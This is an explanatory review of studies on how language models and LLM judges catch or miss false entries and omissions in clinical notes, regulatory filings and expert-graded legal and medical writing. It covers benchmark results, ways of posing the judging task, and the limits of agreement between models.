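| GPT-4.1 | 63.8% | 54.2% | 21% |
| Doctor 1 | 68.6% | 60.0% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 67.9% | 63.1% | about 28% |

The paper gives the last column only for GPT-4.1, but the other figures follow from its results. GPT-5 flagged 451 of the 475 texts that contained errors, and its overall accuracy was 74.05%:

Texts judged correctly: 0.7405 × 925 = 685

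Correct texts left alone: 685 − 451 = 234 of 450

Correct texts wrongly flagged: 216 of 450 = 48%

The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 21%, which matches the published rate. For the doctors, the result is approximate because the paper does not report how many of the texts they reviewed were correct.

GPT-4.1 fits the paper's description. It did worse on management errors than on diagnostic errors, and worse than either doctor on both. The doctors also did worse on management errors, so part of the difficulty comes from the errors themselves. GPT-5 did equally well on both types and located far more errors than the doctors did. Flagging too many texts cannot explain this result, because a model also has to pick the right sentence out of many. But GPT-5 flagged nearly half of the error-free texts, so a clinician using it would spend a lot of time dismissing false alarms.

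When GPT-4.1 tried to locate errors in the 925 texts, the researchers found that it picked a nearby but wrong sentence in 143, misread a negation such as "no evidence of" in 72, and failed to connect information across sentences in 44. Negation therefore caused more mistakes than the long chains of reasoning that the paper emphasises, though some of the near misses may have had the same cause as the failures to connect information.

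### When the next reader is also a model

A false entry that the clinician misses stays in the record, where another model may use it to write the next document. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI documentation and added text to them. They then had seven language models summarise each patient's stay for the discharge summary. All seven were open models that the researchers could run on their own computers.

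The first experiment lengthened the records with AI-written summaries of earlier notes. When these summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models' output matched the clinician's own summary less closely than when the added text was copied from earlier notes, by around one point on a 100-point scale of word overlap. When AI summaries made up half of the record, the main model's accuracy, which another model rated from 1 to 5, was 0.47 points lower than with the same amount of copied text. That drop is about half the normal variation between attempts.

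Adding copied notes or generic template text left the results about the same, and rewording the copied notes with AI made no consistent difference. The AI summaries affected the results through their content, not their style. The models' own summaries mainly became longer and included more statements that the clinician's version lacked. Calling this harm may be too strong, because some of those statements could be true and the share that contradicted the clinician barely changed.

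In the second experiment, which is closer to the problem of tentative remarks, the researchers inserted a diagnosis that was absent from the record and worded it as a possibility nobody had ruled out. The main model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the six models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

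The models turned the possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. This is good evidence that they can preserve a hedge, although their instructions told them to. Repeating the diagnosis was not a misreading, since the record did mention it. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also repeated it most often, so models that follow a record more faithfully may be more likely to pass on its mistakes.

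Overall quality scores barely changed when an inserted diagnosis was present, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice the problem. A clinician co-author reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the insertions were unsupported by the record. The main model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

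## Omissions in clinical notes and why checking models miss them

An omission in a clinical note is harder to catch than a false entry because it leaves no words for a later reader to question. Suppose a patient with an infected cut tells her doctor that an antibiotic, clindamycin, once made her face swell. The scribe's note covers the cut, the examination, the diagnosis and the plan, but does not mention clindamycin. Every heading has text under it and every sentence is true, so the note looks complete, and the next doctor may prescribe the drug.

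To find an omission, a checker has to compare the note with the conversation and decide which of the missing facts matter. Most don't, which is why a good note is much shorter than the conversation. False statements are easier to find, because a checker can take each sentence of the note and search the transcript for support.

Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements.

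### Missing lines in poems and code

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice missing text. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and records of changes to computer code. Each model received both the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines, a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly.

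The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 70%, scoring 96% on the numbers but only 40% on the code. Fu and colleagues also tested three models on a version in which they inserted lines instead of removing them. Those models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place in a poem or a program even to someone who had never seen the original, which may explain some of the difference.

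Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input as it processes each word. A deleted line leaves nothing in the edited document for attention to pick out. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

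This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many, which would help any person or model. The missing lines are still in the original document, so a model could look for each line of the original in the edited version. The models may have difficulty partly because they don't work that way.

Current models may do much better on this test, because *AbsenceBench* tested models from early 2025 or before. Newer models still have a similar weakness with images. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited images to remove an essential part of the subject, then asked nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for human annotators. When the models were wrong, all nine answered more often that the part was clearly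 visible than that it was hard to see. A viewer who relied on how such things usually look would make the same mistake.

### Notes with one known error

The team that audited the three commercial scribes also built a test for LLM judges that check clinical notes. Each of the test's 500 pairs has a clean note and a copy with one known error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

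To make the clean notes, a model first listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model calls checked the list. On consultations that the researchers had scripted, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down. A model then corrected each consultation's existing note against the list, because even clinicians' notes had gaps and errors.

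Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the checks, often because a mention survived or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also made notes in which they deliberately left part of the fact or a full restatement of it.

Two models from different companies graded how much each omission mattered. Under the written rubric, an omission is critical if it could plausibly change treatment or create a safety risk, as a missing drug allergy would. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. The two models' grades agreed fairly well (kappa 0.66), and the researchers used the lower grade when they differed. In an earlier trial without the rubric, the grades from two other models barely agreed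 (kappa 0.18).

### Eight ways of asking a judge

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for the judge, all using the same GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off. The designs varied in three ways. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times with the answers combined.

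The main measure, paired discrimination, compares a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair. Suppose the judge gives 9 to the clean note about the infected cut and 7 to the copy without the allergy. It earns one point for ranking them correctly. If both notes get a 9, it earns half a point, and if the flawed note scores higher, it earns nothing. The average over all pairs is 0.5 for a judge that tosses a coin, and also for one that gives every note the same score. One of the eight designs ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 63%:

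0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585

Removing a fact is an effect-changing edit, yet in nearly two thirds of the pairs it made no difference to this judge's score.

The table covers the 495 pairs used for the main results. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a note when it saw only that note, as it would in practice.

| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination: added or altered content | Discrimination: omissions | Flagged: notes with omissions | Flagged: clean notes |
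|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
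| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Scores range from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The first four designs don't test omissions fairly, because those judges weren't asked to look for them and leaving out the allergy makes no remaining sentence false. But the four judges that were asked about completeness still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. On single notes, asking about completeness mostly made the yes/no judges flag more notes of every kind, including about a third of the clean ones.

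Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gap, reaching 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.68 on omissions when it scored support and completeness once. But it was more useful on single notes than the GPT-family model, flagging 20% of those with omissions and 2% of the clean ones. This may be partly because its reasoning cannot be switched off completely.

### Rewording the question

Composo, the company behind the study, already used a judge whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting the instructions to ignore omissions did not help, as discrimination on omissions went from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling the judge to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 0.556, which is still close to chance. The judge then flagged 26% of the notes with omissions instead of 13%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 12%.

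The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model rewrite it based on its mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. No gain from their main search held up on consultations the program had not seen.

An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but with reasoning switched off the judge had no room to do this. When the researchers let the same model reason at length with the same prompt, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

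### Listing the facts and checking each one

The researchers' own repair follows the same procedure in separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 on average, and in the example one of them is the reaction to clindamycin.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by severity. The allergy is critical.
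3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent. Facts marked absent get a second look.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with questions such as "Does the note record that clindamycin made the patient's face swell?", which give the judge something definite to look for.

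The rule for flagging a note matters as much as the list of facts. In a test on 47 consultations, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging notes that covered too small a share of the facts caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the share. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with omissions covered 92.9%.

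The table compares this pipeline with the single prompt from the earlier search. That prompt runs with reasoning on and flags any note scoring below 10.

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Discrimination on added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
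| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt catches more and costs less, but a clinician who receives a score of 9 has to reread the whole note. The pipeline would point to the clindamycin allergy. It needs a second judge to find false statements, though, because an invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the list. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from three and seven clean notes out of 112.

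Neither set of rates carried over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their scribe audit, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline caught 52% of those 87 but also flagged 22% of the notes in which the audit had found no errors. The single prompt caught 85% and flagged 44%. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the audit could have missed omissions. With a new cut-off chosen on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32% with 5% false alarms. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off in the same way.

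### How much the form of the task explains

The researchers used the same 47 consultations to try to separate the possible reasons for the improvement. A judge giving one overall score had a discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634, letting it reason raised it to 0.670, and doing both raised it to 0.699. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact without extended reasoning, reached 0.786.

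Part of the failure therefore lies in how the task is posed. The judge could often identify a missing fact when asked about it directly, but missed the same kind of absence when asked for a verdict on the whole note. This suggests that these models have some ability to recognise omissions. Reasoning alone closed almost half of the gap, so the wording and structure of the question only partly explain the failure. Even with the better methods, the judge missed most of the flawed notes.

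The pipeline might do well because its list of facts happens to match the answer key, since the researchers also started building the test by listing facts from the transcript. This is less likely because a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and a list made by the judge model itself, did about as well on discrimination (0.80). In ten cases where the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, a physician who did not know which was which sided with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the authors, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that the omissions in the benchmark are real documentation failures.

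Lin and colleagues used a similar approach for summaries of hospital stays, but their system learned what matters from 5,000 past admissions, based on which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tended to carry over into the summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 omissions per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, the average was 3.3.

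The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation beside each suspected omission, which may have made them more willing to agree. The method could also have a form-matching problem. It ranks facts by how often clinicians have included similar ones, so it might rank an unusual fact low even if it is vital for one patient.

### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

Both methods that Fox and colleagues recommend fail when the main statement of a fact is missing but a restatement remains under another heading. The examples in this table are invented, and the results are for the main set of 293 omissions.

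| What remains | Example | Pairs | Discrimination, best of the eight designs | Caught by the single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No mention of clindamycin or the swelling | 150 | 0.690 | 53% |
| A fragment | "Facial swelling last year", with no drug named | 86 | 0.607 | 28% |
| A restatement | No entry under "Allergies", but the plan reads "avoid clindamycin, previous facial swelling" | 57 | 0.526 | 7% |

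Of the 57 notes that contained a restatement, the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for clean notes, and the pipeline flagged none.

It is debatable whether they should have flagged any. The note still records the allergy, so a judge that flags nothing may have read it correctly. Without these 57 pairs, the pipeline's catch rate would be 31% and the single prompt's 44%. But a doctor in a hurry may look only under "Allergies", and in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the restatement was under a different heading from the deleted text. The researchers suggest checking each section of the note separately, which would treat the problem as a misplaced fact.

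### What physicians catch

Human reviewers seem to miss omissions and other errors about equally often. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) conjectures that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes, but the results from Biro and colleagues count against this.

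The physicians caught omissions at close to the rate of the two repaired methods (25% to 37%), but the results are only roughly comparable because the physicians reviewed messages without the source document, while the models had the full transcript. In another study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians with the source beside them found about half of the omissions. A clinician signing a scribe's note has usually just seen the patient and may remember the allergy, which could help more than a transcript would. But the physicians who reviewed the messages missed at least two thirds of both kinds of error, so a signature is weak evidence that a note is complete.

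## Regulatory filings: recognising a disclosure and finding what is missing

A doctor who signs a note has usually seen the patient, but an investor may know only what a company's filing discloses. The investor has to recognise what each statement discloses and notice when the company should have disclosed more.

### Similar sentences, different disclosures

A leverage ratio compares a company's debt with a measure such as its earnings. An annual report might contain both of these sentences:

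> The Company shall not permit its leverage ratio to exceed 4.0.
>
> The Company's leverage ratio was 2.6 at the end of the year.

The first is a covenant, a promise to a lender, and breaking it often gives the lender more control over the company. The second reports a fact and doesn't restrict the company. A program that searched for "leverage ratio" near a number would treat them alike.

Changing a word or two can also turn a warning about a risk into a report of an event, as when "a cyberattack may expose our data" becomes "a cyberattack has exposed our data". In October 2024 the SEC charged the technology company Unisys with describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its systems. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures*. It neither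 admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. A model reading only the filing could not have caught this, because the filing left out the facts that made the warning misleading.

Companies often leave a general warning in place after something goes wrong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents involving AI systems to the filings of the companies responsible. In 845 cases the company had already disclosed that type of risk and continued to do so. Companies left the passage unchanged in their next filing in 378 of these cases, and reported the incident itself in only ten of the 845. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, so this is not evidence of lawbreaking.

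In simple cases, strong models can tell an effect that "may" happen from one that "has" happened. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol whether companies in short constructed passages had already felt an effect. Both models said yes for all 20 passages with a real effect and no for all 40 in which the effect was only possible or the event was hypothetical.

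Four smaller open models did less well on real filings. Gun had them list the economy-wide or industry-wide shocks that had affected each company. Claude then checked samples of their records and judged that only 53% to 68% described an effect the company had actually experienced. The smaller models had to find the passages in long documents, and Claude's test was somewhat stricter than their instructions, so the results don't fairly compare the models' reading ability. Nobody validated the judges against human coders.

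### The right line and the wrong number

The meaning of a figure in a financial table also depends on the text around it, which can show whether the figure is in thousands or millions and whether it covers a quarter or nine months. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested whether ten small open models could read such figures, using 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings. Each model saw three pages and had to give the figure and its scale, and quote the line it came from. An automatic check rejected an answer if the quotation was not on the page or did not contain the figure.

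The ten models' accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%. Together they gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and in another 30% the model took a figure from the wrong column or period of the right line. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model, quoted the correct line for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, but then answered −$2,874 million instead of the correct $3,145 million.

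In these cases the model found the disclosure but misread it, and the genuine quotation made the answer look reliable. The percentages cover only the errors that a quotation check misses. All five models that could also reason before answering made fewer of these errors when they did so. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, went from 110 to 61. Giving a model a second try after a failed check never reduced these errors, and sometimes increased them, because the model found a line that contained its wrong figure.

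When the requested figure was not on the pages, the models correctly answered "not found" 77.6% to 100% of the time. The question specified what to look for, which makes an absence much easier to notice.

### What agreement between models can hide

Some companies and researchers run several models on the same document, accept the answers the models agree on and send only the disagreements to a person. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, tested this practice on debt covenants in 15,600 annual reports filed between 2000 and 2025. Four open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families looked for numerical limits such as the 4.0 above. Keyword rules selected the passages that all four models read, typically about 12% of a document.

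Comparing two models reveals only the errors that they do not share. Suppose that two models add up a company's debts, which total $500 million, but the software never shows them an exhibit describing an $80 million loan. Model A also counts a $5 million loan twice:

Model A: 500 − 80 + 5 = 425

Model B: 500 − 80 = 420

The answers differ by 5. If the software included the exhibit, the models would report 505 and 500, which also differ by 5. The $80 million error affects both answers equally, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

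(truth + shared error + A's own error) − (truth + shared error + B's own error) = A's own error − B's own error

The same is true of yes-or-no answers. If a company's only leverage limit is in an exhibit that neither model was given, both will answer that there is no limit, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Gun showed this effect by changing one rule. At first, only covenants in the main report counted, and each model flagged about one filing in five. When covenants in attached loan agreements also counted, the share each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. In 310 filings, all four models switched from "no" to "yes". The new rule also cut the apparent growth in covenant disclosure since the early 2000s from about 13 points to less than 8. The agreement rate alone would have given a researcher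 little reason to suspect that the first trend was inflated.

### Why all four models missed the same limits

To find out how often the models were wrong together, Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read 420 of the filings in full. They found a limit in 138 of the 140 filings that all four original models had flagged, and in 16 of the 220 that none had flagged. After weighting the sample and adding 50 similar cases found another way, Gun estimated that 5.2% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed about one in eight of the filings that contained a limit.

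If the models were simply misreading covenants, at least some of the 16 sampled misses should have been clauses that they saw and failed to recognise. None was. Gun traced every one to a rule that all four models shared:

| Why all four models missed the limit | Filings |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The clause was outside the selected passages | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
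| The clause ran across a page break, so the software rejected the quotations | 1 |

In the last case, all four models had extracted the clause correctly. A better reader using the same software would have made most of these errors too, so the remedy is to change the rules. Under a narrower definition, limited to tests that a borrower must meet continuously, only about 1% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong.

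However, the finding does not rule out misreading. Even if one in six shared misses were an overlooked clause, a sample of 16 would contain none about one time in twenty. The finding also covers only the limits that all four models missed. Where the models disagreed, the full reading found a limit in 48 of 60 filings, so some models had overlooked or misclassified limits that others identified in the same passages.

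The 50 additional cases look more like misreading. They come from a group of 56 filings in which all four models extracted a real debt covenant, such as a minimum net worth under a credit agreement, but labelled it as something other than debt. The software then discarded it. In 44 of the filings, all four recognised the main clause as a financial test but labelled it as a capital requirement imposed by a regulator, not a lender. Banks face many such requirements, which look much like loan covenants.

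The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it listed leverage and capital requirements as typical of regulators. But about a quarter of the clauses were coverage ratios, which were not on the list. A later model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, was given the same prompt and correctly counted 41 of the 56, so the prompt alone does not explain the errors. These filings make up only about 0.4% of the total, but they are the study's clearest evidence of form-matching.

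The full readings also came from language models, and two such readers could make the same mistakes. Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts. The readers had settled on a verdict for 30 of these, and Gun agreed on 24, disagreed on two and could not decide on four.

### How the counting rules change the result

Gun's companion study, *From Prompt to Variable*, shows how much a result can depend on rules applied after the models have answered. It reused the stored answers about economic shocks and varied two of these rules. One was whether to use only the risk-factor section or also the business description and management's discussion of results. The other was whether to count only 42 named events, such as COVID-19, or also a residual category for other economy-wide shocks.

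The table shows results for one model, Gemma 4 26B, on 8,987 filings. The last column compares companies the model flagged with those it did not. It gives the difference in how often they showed signs of trouble with their lenders, after adjusting for year, industry and the length of the risk-factor section.

| Sections used | Shocks counted | Filings flagged | Difference in signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
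| Risk factors | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| All three | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
| Risk factors | Named and other | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three | Named and other | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

Companies exposed to shocks seem less likely to be in trouble with their lenders under the narrowest rules, but more likely under the broadest. This reversal occurred for all four models, though it was statistically detectable for only two.

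Part of the reversal may come from the models' misreading. The judges rejected 17 of 68 records sampled from Gemma's residual category because those records did not describe an economy-wide or industry-wide shock. Some described the company's own losses or bankruptcy, which would naturally accompany trouble with lenders. When Gun removed records containing words such as "losses" or "default", the last figure in the table fell from +5.3 to +2.1. Here the choice of rule and the models' errors reinforced each other, because the broader rule included the category that the models used least accurately.

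A rule that seems cautious can also distort the results. The original software rejected a model's entire response if any quotation in it failed a check. For the chip maker Skyworks, four of 32 quotations about risk factors failed, so the software also rejected an unrelated answer about economic shocks, even though that answer had passed. All four models had usable answers for 77.6% of risk-factor sections under this rule, and for 98.6% when each part of a response was judged separately.

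### Finding what a company has left out

In all of these studies, somebody had already decided what the models should look for, whereas SEC staff who review a filing have to decide for themselves what is missing. If a company attributes 40% revenue growth to strong demand, the sentence sounds like an explanation, but an examiner may want to know how much of the growth came from higher prices, new customers or acquisitions.

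*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilds this process from the SEC's published letters to companies. The benchmark contains 380 rounds of review involving 96 companies, nearly all preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The researchers divided the SEC staff's comments into 6,099 separate requirements. One copy of GPT-6.1 Sol acts as the reviewer and reads the filing without seeing the real letter. Another acts as the company's lawyer and can request facts from the historical record and edit the filing. A change promised in a reply earns credit only if it appears in the filing.

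In one version, the instructions stayed the same. In the other, a model used feedback from completed cases to write guidance for later ones, such as a reminder to search the whole filing for statements that contradict an edit.

| | Fixed instructions | With learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements discovered | 35.45% | 36.86% |
| Requirements fulfilled | 24.28% | 27.96% |
| Rounds with every requirement fulfilled | 15 of 380 | 19 of 380 |
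| Audited rounds with a harmful revision | 5.8% | 4.5% |

A harmful revision adds an unsupported or contradictory claim, or damages a disclosure that was sound. The percentages correspond to 22 and 17 rounds. The learned guidance mainly improved the editing. With it, the system fulfilled 76% of the requirements it discovered, up from 69%, while the share it discovered hardly changed. The reviewer had never raised 87.6% of the requirements that remained unfulfilled. Other current models did no better overall. In a simpler system, Claude Opus 5.5 fulfilled 23.7% of the requirements and Gemini 4 Argon 21.1%.

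Models that check clinical notes for omissions have a similar weakness. The low discovery rate also resembles form-matching, because a section can have all the usual headings and still lack the explanation an investor needs. But the rate could also be low because the typical filing runs to about 112,000 words, or because the answer key contains only what particular SEC staff chose to raise, so a model gets no credit for finding a different but genuine gap. Nobody measured how many of one examiner's comments a second examiner would have made, so 37% could be closer to human performance than it looks, or further from it.

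GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well its grades agreed with human ones, which adds more uncertainty. They ran the comparison on a single ordering of the cases, so the 3.7-point gain might differ with another.

The worked examples include some careful reading. In one, a company had reported that its revenue rose by $1.5 billion without saying how much came from acquisitions. The system obtained the revenue of an acquired business, $362.6 million, and added it to the filing. It did not make the natural mistake of describing that figure as the acquisition's contribution to growth.

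In another case, the system corrected the payment terms of an agreement by the drug company Evolus but didn't explain to the SEC why exact royalty rates should stay confidential, even though it had been given the reasons. This omission left two of the five requirements unmet.

### A drug application without "critical" errors

Regulatory filings also include applications to test new drugs on people. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AutoIND, a system that drafts parts of these applications. The study came from Weave, which sells the system, and the drug company Takeda. AutoIND used GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete 2024 model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

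The system used about 30,000 pages of reports to draft summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two past applications. The drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours each for human writers. One regulatory writer scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on a list of criteria, and Eser and colleagues converted the scores into percentages of the maximum.

Correctness was above 89% in every section. But in the toxicology sections, emphasis scored 6.7% for one application and 37% for the other, and completeness scored 32% and 59%. The drafts described methods at length and gave too little space to the results that a regulator would use to judge safety. They were also three to five times as long as an expert's version. A system that reproduces the form of a study summary without recognising which findings matter would probably write drafts like these, but a prompt that asked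 for the wrong level of detail could also produce them.

Eser and colleagues report that they detected no critical errors. They had defined a critical error in advance as one likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their two examples were assigning the wrong NOAEL ("no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which no harmful effect is observed in a study) and leaving out the dose-formulation analysis, a mandatory check on the doses prepared for a study.

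The paper lists both kinds of error. AutoIND assigned NOAELs to *in vitro* studies, which test cells or tissue outside a living body and so do not produce a NOAEL. Toxicology summaries often report a NOAEL, so the model may have added one to fit the template. The drafts also left out the required dose-formulation analysis every time.

The assessor may have thought that a regulator would notice these mistakes and not be misled. The expert panel concluded that no single error would necessarily prevent acceptance. But the paper doesn't explain why errors it had named as critical weren't counted as critical when they occurred. Its list of critical errors also includes claiming a link between dose and response where none existed, and reporting an increase as a decrease or the reverse. The high correctness score is therefore weak evidence that the drafts got the important facts right.

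## How far expert ratings can be trusted

AutoIND's high score for correctness came from one regulatory writer. Much of the evidence about language models in law and medicine rests on expert ratings like this one, because two good judgments or clinical notes can differ in almost every sentence. A rating depends on the rater, what the rater can see, the instructions, the scale and any answer key. Each of these can allow a document with the right form to get credit for content it doesn't have.

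### The rater and the materials

Lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes, must write a judgment on a test case in two hours. To pass, they must score at least 50 points out of 100 and make no fundamental errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the 2025 exam. The official examiners marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria from the official documents.

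The examiners gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model. GPT-4o gave 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik. Style and language were worth 10 points, so GPT-4o must have given Bielik at least 75 for substance, compared with the examiners' 5. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided, referred to claims that did not exist, and offered no interpretation of the law.

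The examiners' marks for form and function differed sharply. The examiners gave GPT-4.1's judgment 18 of the 20 points for construction and none of the 30 for its use of legal provisions. The other two models also got zero for provisions.

However, the human examiners and GPT-4o did not mark under equal conditions. Each request to GPT-4o contained the marking instructions and the judgment, so it had to rely on memory to tell whether the articles a model cited were real. Some of the articles Claude cited were not. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and three judgments are a very small sample.

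A study of patient messages seems to support the same conclusion. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 model-drafted replies to patients at Stanford Health Care. Two versions of an LLM judge reviewed the same drafts, and one version also saw up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies.

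| Drafts flagged for | LLM judge | LLM judge with past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication | 37 | 32 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that human reviewers may be more attuned to clinical nuance, and language models better at spotting differences of style. The counts only partly support this. The model judges reported fewer reasoning errors than the physician because they flagged fewer drafts, and each judge reported a reasoning error in every draft it flagged. They differed more from the physician on communication, which they also criticised in almost nine out of ten of the drafts they flagged, compared with fewer than three in ten for the physician. The judges may have had trouble telling an awkward reply from a clinically wrong one.

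The physician also knew things that the judges did not. The physician's count exceeded the judges' counts most for workflow errors, which depend on a clinic's own procedures, and some clinics have never written those procedures down. Because the physician's labels were the answer key, any error the physician missed counted as a false alarm when a judge reported it.

### The instruction

In the audit of three AI scribes, the reviewing models were told to reject a proposed error whenever they could defend doing so. To measure the effect of this strict standard, Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction for a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and kept the evidence and all the settings the same. The share of proposed errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

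Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error, depending on the standard. Under the strict instruction, the share of proposed errors that the models confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A hospital choosing between B and C could therefore have picked either, depending on instructions it would probably never see.

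The choice of reviewer also mattered, but less. With the strict instruction, one model working alone found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes, and a model from another company found them in 54.8%.

All of these reviewers were models, so the experiment does not show that clinicians would respond as strongly to a change in wording. The audit's human evidence is a blind check in which two clinicians judged that nearly all the confirmed errors they saw, and all 13 of the rejected ones, were real errors. If they were right, the strict standard accepts few false errors but also rejects real ones, and clinicians' own standard may be closer to the lenient one.

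But the models had themselves rated those 13 as important, and neither clinician's sample included a claim that the researchers knew to be false. Adding a few such claims would have shown whether the clinicians were agreeing with every flag.

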